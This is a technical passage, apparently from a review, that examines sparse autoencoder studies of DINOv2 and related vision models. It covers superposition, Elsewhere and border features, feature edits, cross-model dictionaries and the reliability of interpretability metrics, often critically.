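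$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i d_i$$

under three conditions:

1. Overcompleteness: the dictionary has far more entries than the space has dimensions ($c \gg d$).
2. Quasi-orthogonality: any two entries have a dot product close to zero ($|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$, with every entry of length one).
3. Sparsity: at most $k$ of the coefficients $z_i$ are nonzero, where $k$ is far smaller than $c$.

The first condition makes the other two necessary. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly orthogonal directions, so the entries of a larger dictionary must overlap. Reading off feature $j$ with a dot product then gives

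$$a \cdot d_j = z_j + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the sum is interference from the other active features. Near-orthogonality keeps each term of the sum small, and sparsity keeps the number of terms small.

Fel and colleagues optimised 32,000 directions to be as evenly spread as possible in 768 dimensions, and the largest overlap between any two was about 0.066. If eight features are active at strength 1, the other seven can interfere with each one by at most 7 × 0.066 = 0.46, and usually by much less because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With 100 active features, interference could reach 6.5, far more than the signal of 1. The dictionary they learned from DINOv2 has larger overlaps than these optimised directions, which is one reason to question the hypothesis.

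An SAE is built on these assumptions, so it will return a sparse dictionary even for vectors that don't satisfy them. The dictionary's existence is not evidence for the hypothesis. Better evidence would be that a few entries reconstruct each vector well, each entry has a consistent meaning, and changing an entry has the effect its meaning predicts.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds the active features back together. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the basic form:

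$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's strength. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second discourages using many features. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

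The three directions from the two-neuron example can serve as a tiny dictionary. Let the encoder take the dot product of the token with each direction, and set the biases to zero. A patch showing a dog's ear with strength 2 has the vector $(1.6, 1.2)$, and the encoder computes:

$$\text{ear: } 2.00, \qquad \text{headlight: } 0.56, \qquad \text{grass: } -1.60$$

ReLU removes grass but leaves a false headlight activation, caused by the overlap between the ear and headlight directions. The reconstruction is therefore $(2.05, 0.86)$ instead of the original $(1.6, 1.2)$. Training could correct this by lowering the encoder's bias or changing its weights. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ corrects it immediately by keeping only the ear activation.

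Now suppose a dog is leaning over the front of a car, and the patch contains an ear of strength 2 and a headlight of strength 1. Its vector is $(2.4, 0.6)$. With $k = 1$, the SAE keeps only the ear, at strength 2.28, and reconstructs $(1.82, 1.37)$. This captures 85% of the vector's squared length but misses the headlight. An SAE with a high reconstruction score can therefore still miss a property that matters to a user.

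### Entries made from real activations

If researchers train an ordinary SAE twice on the same data, they can get noticeably different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues therefore used an archetypal SAE, in which every dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_{m} S_{im}\, c_m, \qquad S_{im} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_m S_{im} = 1$$

To keep the problem manageable, Fel and colleagues grouped DINOv2's activations into 128,000 clusters and used the cluster centres $c_m$ in place of the individual activations. Each dictionary entry in their archetypal sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a mixture of these centres. An entry might be 70% one cluster of fox ears and 30% another. An ordinary SAE can choose any direction that lowers its error, including one that no token comes near. The archetypal constraint rules out such directions, and Fel and colleagues say this makes the dictionary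 more reproducible.

They also say that the constraint keeps the entries "in-distribution", meaning similar to vectors the model produces. This claim is too strong, because the average of an ear vector and a headlight vector satisfies the constraint even if no patch has a vector like it. Later in the same paper, they find that straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the region where real tokens lie. Every point on such a line is a weighted average of the two tokens.

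### The 32,000-feature dictionary

Fel and colleagues trained their SAE on DINOv2-B with registers, using about 1.4 million ImageNet images. At 261 tokens per image, the training set contained roughly 365 million vectors. The dictionary has 32,000 entries, about 42 for every dimension of the space, and each token uses 8 of them. (The method applies this limit as an average over a batch, so some tokens use more than 8 and others fewer.)

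The reconstructions account for over 88% of the variance in the activations, even though each uses only eight entry numbers and eight strengths to represent 768 numbers. The remaining variance could be noise, or it could contain weak but useful properties like the headlight in the example.

Most features are active on only some images, but three are active throughout the dataset and indicate a token's position. Hundreds are active only on register tokens. Fel and colleagues found that the more often a feature is active, the weaker it tends to be when active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports the opposite for its DINOv2 SAEs, in which features with higher average values are active more often. The two studies may have averaged over different sets of tokens, or the pattern may depend on the type of SAE rather than on DINOv2.

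### Which features a task uses

To find out what the features are useful for, Fel and colleagues examined linear probes for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Such a probe has a weight vector $w_j$ for each output, such as "rabbit", and computes the score $y_j = x \cdot w_j$, leaving aside any constant. Replacing the token $x$ with its SAE reconstruction gives

$$y_j \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

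The score is now a sum with one term for each feature. Averaging over all tokens in a set of test images gives the importance of feature $i$ for output $j$:

$$\phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Suppose a rabbit-ear feature has an average activation of 0.1 and a dot product of 3 with the rabbit weights. Its importance is the product of the two, 0.3. A grass feature with an average activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. Because the calculation is linear, removing the ear feature from every token would lower the average rabbit score by exactly 0.3. Linearity is also why several standard methods of assigning importance, including setting a feature to zero and multiplying its gradient by its value, give the same result here.

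The average can still be misleading. A toilet feature may determine the prediction in every bathroom photograph but score low because few photographs show bathrooms. A feature that is equally active on all tokens can score high even though it adds the same constant to every prediction and so doesn't help distinguish images. Like any probe result, the score also doesn't show how DINOv2 itself uses the features.

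Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation, which used more than depth estimation. Fel and colleagues think this is partly because the classification probe has more outputs. The 100 most important features for each task were also more similar to one another than features in random sets were. The selection method guarantees some similarity, because features that have large dot products with the same weight vectors must have something in common.

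### Elsewhere features

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features is active almost everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, it is active on the lawn but not on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. In the examples they show, for rabbits, foxes and cats, such a feature ranks among the top three for its class.

An ordinary grass or background detector would produce a similar pattern in that one photograph. Removing the rabbit turns off the Elsewhere feature, but a grass detector would stay active on the grass.

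Fel and colleagues tested this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and measures the effect. For each location $i$ they computed the feature's average activation over the masks $m$ that leave that location visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\,g(x \odot m)\ \middle|\ m_i = 1\,\right]$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the masked image, and $g$ runs it through DINOv2 and the SAE. Suppose an image has two regions, rabbit and grass, and the experimenter independently hides each one half the time. If the feature has strength 1 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, the rabbit region scores 1 and the grass region scores 0.5, while a grass detector would give the reverse. The real maps, each computed from 8,000 masked images, highlighted the animal, although the feature was active on the tokens around it.

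The background tokens must have received information about the animal through attention. This is good evidence that an Elsewhere feature depends on the object, but weaker evidence for Fel and colleagues' preferred interpretation, that the feature represents a learned negation ("not the object, but the object exists").

A simpler explanation is that every token in the image, including those on the rabbit, carries a weak signal that a rabbit is present. The SAE keeps only about eight features per token. On the rabbit, stronger features for ears, fur and eyes could take those places, so the weak signal would appear only on the background. In that case, the gap over the rabbit would come from the SAE's limit, not from DINOv2. One could test this by comparing the SAE encoder's values for the feature on rabbit and background tokens before the SAE discards the smaller ones.

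Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence about the object over many tokens makes classification more robust, since some of it remains if the object is partly hidden. This would explain why the features help a classifier that averages patch tokens, but not why DINOv2 learned them, since it was trained without such a classifier. The patch-level loss is a possible cause, because it is lower when tokens carry information about the rest of the image.

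### Why Elsewhere features mislead heatmaps

Researchers often display a feature as a heatmap, which colours each patch by how active the feature is there. Heatmaps of Elsewhere features are easy to misread, because people tend to assume that a feature is about whatever the bright patches show. In the rabbit photograph, the lawn would be bright and the rabbit dark, so the feature's high importance for "rabbit" would wrongly suggest that the classifier identifies rabbits by their surroundings.

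An engineer who believed this might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Removing the feature would probably lower the rabbit score, which would seem to confirm that the classifier depends on grass. Collecting more photos of rabbits indoors might not help, because the feature could be just as active on a carpet.

In a blog post about the work, Fel and colleagues recommend combining activation maps with experiments that change the image. An activation map shows where a feature is active, and masking parts of the image shows which parts cause that activity. These locations can differ for any feature in a transformer. Elsewhere features are an extreme case, with the two maps almost opposites.

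### Border features

Segmentation depends on a different group of features. Fel and colleagues report that the 50 most important are all active in narrow bands along the edges of objects. The patches show things as varied as animals' ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins, but they consistently lie on the outline. The features also point in similar directions and form a tight cluster in a two-dimensional map of the dictionary.

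This suggests that DINOv2 represents "edge of an object" as partly separate from the kind of object. These features follow the outlines of whole objects, whereas a detector of brightness edges would also be active on stripes and shadows. But the evidence comes mainly from looking at where the features are active, and Fel and colleagues don't describe a masking test for them like the one for Elsewhere features.

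The high rank of outline features is also slightly odd. The segmentation probe classifies each patch separately, and the presence of an edge in a patch doesn't indicate whether the patch belongs to a cat or a sofa. The averaging in the importance score may partly explain the ranking. Most photographs contain outlines, but any one category appears in only a minority of them, so averaging favors outline features.

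### Editing the features of a patch

Stevens and colleagues tested features by changing them. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch tokens from the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-B, and trained a linear probe to label patches in ADE20K. They then edited the features as follows:

1. Encode the token $x$ as features $f$, and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
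3. Change one or more values in $f$ to get $f'$.
4. Decode $f'$ into a new reconstruction, $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, so that $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run $x$ and $x'$ through the rest of the model and the probe, and compare the results.

The fifth step prevents the SAE's own mistakes from affecting the comparison. Substituting the definitions shows that the whole procedure is equivalent to

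$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

so changing one feature moves the token along one direction and leaves everything else in place.

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene, the probe relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing other features removed a painting, a toilet and a bed from the predicted labels, and the patches labelled as a bed became "pillow" and "table". Suppressing a feature that seemed to represent cars also removed a van, so "car" was too narrow a name for it.

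These edits show that the features affect the probe's output roughly as their names suggest. Although border features dominate the ranking, the edits also show that a category feature that is rare across the dataset can still determine a region's label.

In each example the rest of the scene kept nearly the same labels, which Stevens and colleagues take as evidence that the features are functionally independent. This evidence is weak because, in the equation, a patch of sky has a sand activation of zero, so suppressing sand gives $f'_i - f_i = 0$ and leaves the patch's vector unchanged. The vector can then change only through attention in the one remaining layer. A better test would add the sand feature to patches that contain other things, or suppress sand in a patch that also contains a towel and check whether the probe still detects the towel.

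The DINOv2 edits are also individual examples, and the paper reports no success rate or comparison with random directions for them. Its most detailed demonstrations used CLIP. In these, suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changes the predicted species from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker.

### Features found in DINOv2 but not in other models

A normal SAE describes one model, so comparing two models means matching two unrelated dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature is meant to represent the same thing in all three models.

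At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$. Each model's decoder $D^{(j)}$ must then reconstruct that model's activations from the same features:

$$Z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\left\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\right\rVert_F$$

If DINOv2's features for a patch can help to reconstruct SigLIP's vector for the same patch, the two models share some information about it.

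To find features specific to one model, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature is active in each model and computed the normalised entropy of the counts:

$$\text{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_k^{(i)} \log p_k^{(i)}$$

where $p_k^{(i)}$ is model $i$'s share of the activations of feature $k$. The result is 1 for a feature that is equally common in all three models and 0 for a feature found in only one. A feature shared equally by two models scores 0.63. The results had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 features, and another near 0.6. Few features scored below 0.2.

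The low-scoring features for DINOv2 mostly concern geometry. Some respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes tilted to the left or right. Others respond to the top face of a box, the corners of box-shaped objects or the brim of a dome. Several of these are plausible cues to depth. SigLIP's features, by contrast, include some that respond both to an object and to writing about it.

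Because SigLIP was trained with captions, these results support the worry that methods based on a text encoder miss much of what DINOv2 represents about layout and shape. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's image-level and patch-level losses. This explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

"Found only in DINOv2" means only that the shared dictionary found no matching activity in two other models. SigLIP might represent converging lines in a way its encoder failed to pick up. The training method also favours shared features, because a limited number of places in the code must serve all three models. DINOv2 may therefore have many more features of its own than this dictionary contains. Only 26% of the universal dictionary's directions for DINOv2 had a close match (cosine similarity above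 0.5) in an SAE trained on DINOv2 alone.

Stevens and colleagues found concepts in CLIP that seem to be missing from DINOv2. One CLIP feature was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. The closest DINOv2 feature was active on the same images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP feature was active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and the team found no single DINOv2 feature that covered them all.

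This pattern makes sense because a caption can connect a flag with a pavement through the word "Brazil", while nothing in DINOv2's training links the two. But a few failed searches in one dictionary are only weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. DINOv2 might represent "Brazil" through a combination of features, or in the part of its activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

### How features build up across layers

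Most of these dictionaries describe the end of the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers the earlier layers too, with a separate SAE for each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and the label-trained ViT. The researchers examined 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as colour, line, texture and object.

In all three models, features in early layers mostly represent simple properties such as colours and lines, and those in later layers increasingly represent objects and their parts. Features in the middle layers are often the hardest to interpret. Some seem to represent things that people can recognise but don't usually have a word for, such as the gap between two objects.

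The researchers then tried to trace how earlier features produce later ones. Their residual replacement model represents each layer by its SAE features and draws connections between features in neighbouring layers. The importance of the connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u - u')$$

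where $m$ is the score for a class and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ across the dataset. A connection is important if $u$ has an unusual value in this image, if changing $u$ changes $d$, and if changing $d$ changes the score. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the most important features and then works backwards, keeping the features in each layer that have the strongest connections to those already selected. The result is called a circuit.

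To check a circuit, the researchers measured how much of the class score it preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the full model gives a score of 10, the empty circuit 2 and the selected circuit 8.8, the faithfulness is 85%. The published figures average over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Faithfulness of the circuit (%) | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
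|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

For DINOv2, circuits made of features preserve about twice as much of the score as circuits made of neurons, which is further evidence that features are the better unit of analysis. A correction for noisy gradients raises the share of the score that feature circuits preserve from 64.1% to 85.1%. Circuits can also include a layer's reconstruction error as a component, so a faithful circuit may contain more than features that people can name.

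A second test measures how much the activity of later features in the circuit falls when the researchers remove earlier ones. The drop was 54.8% for DINOv2 and 33.9% for random circuits. The connections therefore have some causal basis, but the difference is smaller than for faithfulness.

The paper's most vivid examples come from the label-trained ViT. In its circuit for a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear first, features for round shapes appear around layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines them at layer 9. The model also has features for curves at different angles, built from features for lines. Removing a graffiti feature, along with similar misleading features for six other classes, made the model less likely to mistake graffiti alone for a freight car.

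DINOv2 may build up its features similarly, since its mix of categories changes with depth in much the same way and its circuits score well. But this work does not trace a comparable example through DINOv2. The class score that the DINOv2 circuits explain also depends on an added classifier.

The method also averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the circuits small enough to read but discards where the feature was active. This matters for DINOv2 because a feature active on the rabbit and an Elsewhere feature active all around it could occupy similar places in the same circuit. The circuit also leaves out the attention heads, so it can show that a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next, but not which head carried the information or which patch it came from.

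## Whether sparse features can be trusted and named

It helps to ask four separate questions about an SAE's dictionary, because it can do well on one and badly on another. Does the dictionary reconstruct the model's activations? Does training from a different random start produce the same entries? Does each feature have one meaning? Does changing a feature change the model's behaviour as its label predicts?

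Treated as a dictionary, DINOv2-B's 768 neurons reconstruct every token perfectly and are the same every time, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which makes it hard to name.

### Reconstruction and stability

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, compared the plain neurons at the end of DINOv2-B with eleven ways of decomposing them. They measured how much variance each method reconstructed, and how well an ImageNet classifier worked on the reconstructions. They also used three measures of meaning:

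- Coherence is the similarity, in the model's own feature space, of the examples on which a unit is most active.
- Label prediction describes each unit by a single concept and scores how well that concept predicts the unit's activation across all the test images.
- The judges' rank orders the twelve options by how coherent three vision-language models found the top examples.

| | Variance reconstructed (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Coherence | Label prediction | Judges' rank |
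|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 100 | 84.3 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 9 |
| PCA | 84.2 | 81.8 | 33.0 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Semi-NMF | 57.2 | 78.3 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 1 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 99.97 | 84.3 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 12 |
| TopK SAE | 88.6 | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Archetypal SAE | 84.8 | 81.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 4 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 90.3 | 82.9 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 3 |
| DUNE | 100 | 84.3 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 2 |

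Good reconstruction is poor evidence that features have clear meanings. The JumpReLU SAE, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, reconstructs almost everything, yet the judges ranked it below the plain neurons. They ranked Semi-NMF first, although this simpler factorisation loses over 40% of the variance.

To test stability, Bağcı and colleagues trained each SAE three times on the same data from different random starts. They matched the dictionary entries between each pair of runs and averaged the similarity of the matches. The archetypal SAE, whose entries must be averages of real activations, scored 86.85%. They class it as stable and the ordinary SAE as unstable, which supports Fel and colleagues' claim that the constraint makes a dictionary more reproducible. The archetypal SAE reconstructs only about four points less variance than the TopK SAE, but its features score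 higher on all three measures of meaning.

An average stability of 87% could mean that every feature shifts a little between runs, or that most return almost exactly and a minority don't return at all. An argument that rests on one feature therefore needs a check that the feature returns when the SAE is retrained. Stability is also weak evidence of meaning. PCA is 100% stable because it has no random start, but its directions are less coherent than the neurons.

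DUNE, the researchers' own method, avoids reconstruction error by splitting neurons instead of learning a new dictionary. A neuron's value is a weighted sum of 3,072 numbers from the previous layer. DUNE takes the tokens on which that value is highest, records how much each of the 3,072 numbers contributed, and groups tokens with similar contributions. It then divides the neuron's weights among subunits, one for each group, so that the subunits always add up to the original neuron.

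DUNE's perfect reconstruction is automatic, since even a random division of the weights would add up correctly. The evidence that DUNE divides them sensibly comes from measures of how meaningful its subunits are. The coherence measure counts two patches as similar if DINOv2 places them close together, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would see the resemblance. DUNE's subunits are also active on most tokens, sometimes with negative values, and different neurons can yield subunits for the same concept. DUNE's stability score of 91.66% was higher than any SAE's, but it measures something slightly different, because DUNE has no random initialization to vary.

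### Predicting a feature from its label

If a label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the feature is active. Researchers at OpenAI turned this idea into an "autointerpretability score" for language models in 2023. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images as follows:

1. Train an SAE on an image model's patch vectors.
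2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images on which a feature is most active. For five of them, give a language model (Gemma) the 16 captions and the feature's strength in each square, from 0 to 10. Ask it what the squares with high values have in common.
4. Give Gemma this explanation with the captions of the other five images and of five random ones, and ask it to predict the strength in all 160 squares.
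5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

They applied this to the small version of DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP, using photographs of birds (CUB), 100 ImageNet classes and the objects in Caltech 101. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and the score is an average over 200 of the most active. The results for DINOv2 were:

| SAE type | Features active at once (%) | Variance reconstructed (%) | Score, birds | Score, ImageNet | Score, Caltech |
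|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 93–97 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TopK | 20 | 91–96 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 98–99 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

When the researchers shuffled the captions, the ordinary SAE's score on birds fell to about zero, so the captions carry information about the features. But even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in a feature's strength.

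Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable features. That agrees with the results from *DUNE*, but two of the three SAE types Chiaburu and colleagues tested are barely sparse. The TopK SAE uses about 2,460 features to describe a vector of 384 numbers, and the ordinary SAE uses about 6,100. Their low scores are weak evidence about dictionaries like Fel and colleagues', which uses eight. The matching-pursuit SAE is a fairer test because it uses at most 100 features for each patch, and it has the best scores on two of the three datasets.

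One published example also shows that a doubtful label can score well. Gemma labelled a DINOv2 feature as green vegetation, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.76. In the data Gemma received, the feature's strength was 6 on a square of blue sky, the same as on a leaf and higher than on a square of grass. In the test data, its strength was 4 on a bird's head and 5 on nearby squares, but only 1 or 2 on the last few squares, which probably came from a random image.

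This feature appears to separate one kind of photograph from another more than it separates plants from birds. Half of the test images strongly activate the feature and the other half are random, so a label that only identifies the kind of photograph can achieve a high correlation. The feature may also resemble the Elsewhere features that Fel and colleagues found, since it was weaker on feathers (3) than on the sky and grass around them.

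### Comparing the score with people

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to people. Participants looked at five images with a feature's strengths marked on them, described what the feature responded to, and predicted its strength in ten more images on a simpler scale of low, medium and high. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions. The study covered two features from the matching-pursuit SAE trained on DINOv2, one active on branches and one on water.

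| Feature | Gemma's score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did (r = 0.62). This is the main evidence that the automatic score reflects human understanding, but it is limited because it comes from only 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Both features are also easy to name, so the study can't show whether Gemma and people agree about obscure ones.

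The people worked from images, not captions, so their success shows that both features have a meaning a person can recognise and use, whatever the faults of the captioning model.

### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autointerpretability score with six common measures, including reconstruction, sparsity, a "monosemanticity score" and the overlap between dictionary entries. Across all 27 combinations of SAE, model and dataset, the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any of the six, and most pairs of the six did not correlate strongly with each other. Sparser SAEs also had more overlap between dictionary entries, although under the linear representation hypothesis an SAE should have both sparsity and low overlap.

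The monosemanticity score should be close to the autointerpretability score, since it measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. With $\tilde{a}_i$ for the feature's strength on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $S_{il}$ for the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, Chiaburu and colleagues define it as

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne l} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_l\,S_{il}$$

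The formula gives higher scores to features that are active more often. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on ten almost identical photographs out of 1,000 and strength 0 on the rest. Only 90 of the 999,000 terms are above zero, so this seemingly perfect feature scores about 0.00009. If the images have an average similarity of 0.1, a useless feature that is strongly active on nearly every image would score about 0.1.

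This probably explains some of the disagreement. For DINOv2 on birds, the monosemanticity score falls from 0.050 to 0.022 to 0.009 as the share of active features falls from 50% to 20% to 0.8%. Raw neurons also have higher monosemanticity scores than SAE features at every layer tested, while SAE features have higher autointerpretability scores. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sum of the weights $\tilde{a}_i\tilde{a}_l$ instead of the number of pairs, which would give the two features in the example scores of about 1 and 0.1.

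The disagreement between these measures is still a useful warning, because researchers publish such scores as evidence of interpretability. But some of the measures may be bad, so the disagreement doesn't show that interpretability has several unrelated components.

### Checking features against annotated concepts

Another approach starts with concepts that people have already marked in the images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and the 80 object categories of the COCO dataset. They trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of CLIP and the small DINOv2, then searched for the features that best matched each concept.

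The match is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that show the concept) with recall (the share of images showing the concept that activate the feature). If 100 images show a striped breast and a feature is active on 50 images, 40 of them striped, precision is 80%, recall is 40% and F1 is 53%. A second feature might be active on most of the remaining striped breasts, so the researchers also looked for groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any member was. Groups matched the concepts better than single features did, and on birds the advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP. Naming features one at a time may therefore work especially poorly for DINOv2, at least in its CLS token.

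A feature can match a concept well by accident. In one example from Klotz and colleagues, the feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on images of tennis, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, they used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one concept, such as whether a bird's breast is solid or striped, or whether a street scene contains an umbrella. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of everyday scenes.

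For the bird pairs, the score is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "striped" group switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.85. Features that respond only to the background would score close to zero.

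Klotz and colleagues then tested several measures on SAEs with random, untrained weights, using CLIP. The new score dropped almost to zero, as it should. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. High scores on these last two measures are therefore not evidence that an SAE's features mean anything.

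Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. This effect was clear in CLIP and milder in DINOv2, where one SAE type kept improving with size. The largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, so the results don't show whether 32,000 is too many. The editing model also makes mistakes. In a blind recheck, the researchers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird edits that their automatic filter had passed.

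### Gaps in general features

A feature with a clear meaning can also be inactive on images that fit its label, a problem researchers call absorption. Suppose a model represents "tennis" as $(1, 0)$ and "racket" as $(0, 1)$, so that a tennis racket has the vector $(1, 1)$. An SAE can reconstruct this vector with two features of strength 1. If its dictionary also has an entry for tennis rackets, $(0.71, 0.71)$, one feature of strength 1.41 is enough. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the single feature, and the "tennis" feature is then zero on a picture of tennis.

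Grandien and colleagues looked for absorption by arranging features into hierarchies. They placed a general feature above a specific one if the general feature was nearly always active when the specific one was. They tested six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2-B and the image representations of Gemma 4, and found sensible groups but few hierarchies with more than two levels. When a general and a specific feature were active together, their strengths were often poorly related. They describe this as a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature is weaker when the specific one is stronger.

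The pattern was similar in all three models, so they attribute it mainly to the way SAEs are trained rather than to the models. That makes it a practical problem for anyone using SAEs to study DINOv2. A search for images that activate the "tennis" feature could miss those with rackets. Removing the feature to test whether a classifier relies on tennis would leave the model's representations of those images unchanged.

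The content of the hierarchies depended on the model. In CLIP, one general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for them.

### Changing a feature and viewing the result

Images that activate a feature often share several properties. A feature active on the pale tails of flying birds could represent the tail's colour, its shape, or flight. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) try to separate such properties by changing the feature in DINOv3 and SigLIP2 and turning the result back into an image. Like Stevens and colleagues, they edit a patch's vector by moving it along the feature's direction. They edit only the patches where the feature is most active, then run the model's last layer and pass the patch vectors to a network trained to reconstruct images. Strengthening the tail feature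 made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour.

To measure whether these images help, they gave a GPT-5.6 model different kinds of evidence about a feature. It then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The test covered 1,000 features for each dataset and model, with pairs of photographs that the image model represented as similar. Guessing would give 50%. For DINOv3, the accuracy was:

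| Evidence about the feature | NABirds (%) | CUB birds (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited reconstructions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Written descriptions were the least useful evidence on every dataset. GPT-5.6 had written them itself from the high-activation images, so putting the feature into words lost information that the images contained. The loss was largest for birds and cars, where the differences are subtle. Low-activation images helped far more than the edited reconstructions, which raised accuracy by one or two points in most cases and slightly lowered it on ImageNet. Comparing high- and low-activation images is a simple improvement that needs no image decoder.

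The edits are not fully reliable. Changing a patch feature moved the monitored activation in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Gu and colleagues changed features of the CLS token indirectly, by editing a combination of the patch features that influence them most, and this succeeded in 87.0% of cases. They attribute the failures to limitations in both the SAE and the decoder. For one CLS feature, the most influential patch feature was an Elsewhere feature, which suggests that such features are not unique to DINOv2 or to Fel and colleagues' dictionary.

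According to Gu and colleagues, a related method by Ferrando and colleagues (2026) uses language models to summarise what happens when a sparse feature is strengthened, but it relies on a space shared by images and language. DINOv2 has no such space, so the method would first need a fitted map, and such maps can produce false labels or miss correct ones.

### Judging a wordless model in words

Caption-based scores are somewhat circular when applied to DINOv2. They count a feature as interpretable if the relevant property appears in a captioning model's output and a language model identifies it. A feature that fails may be meaningless, or it may represent something that captions leave out.

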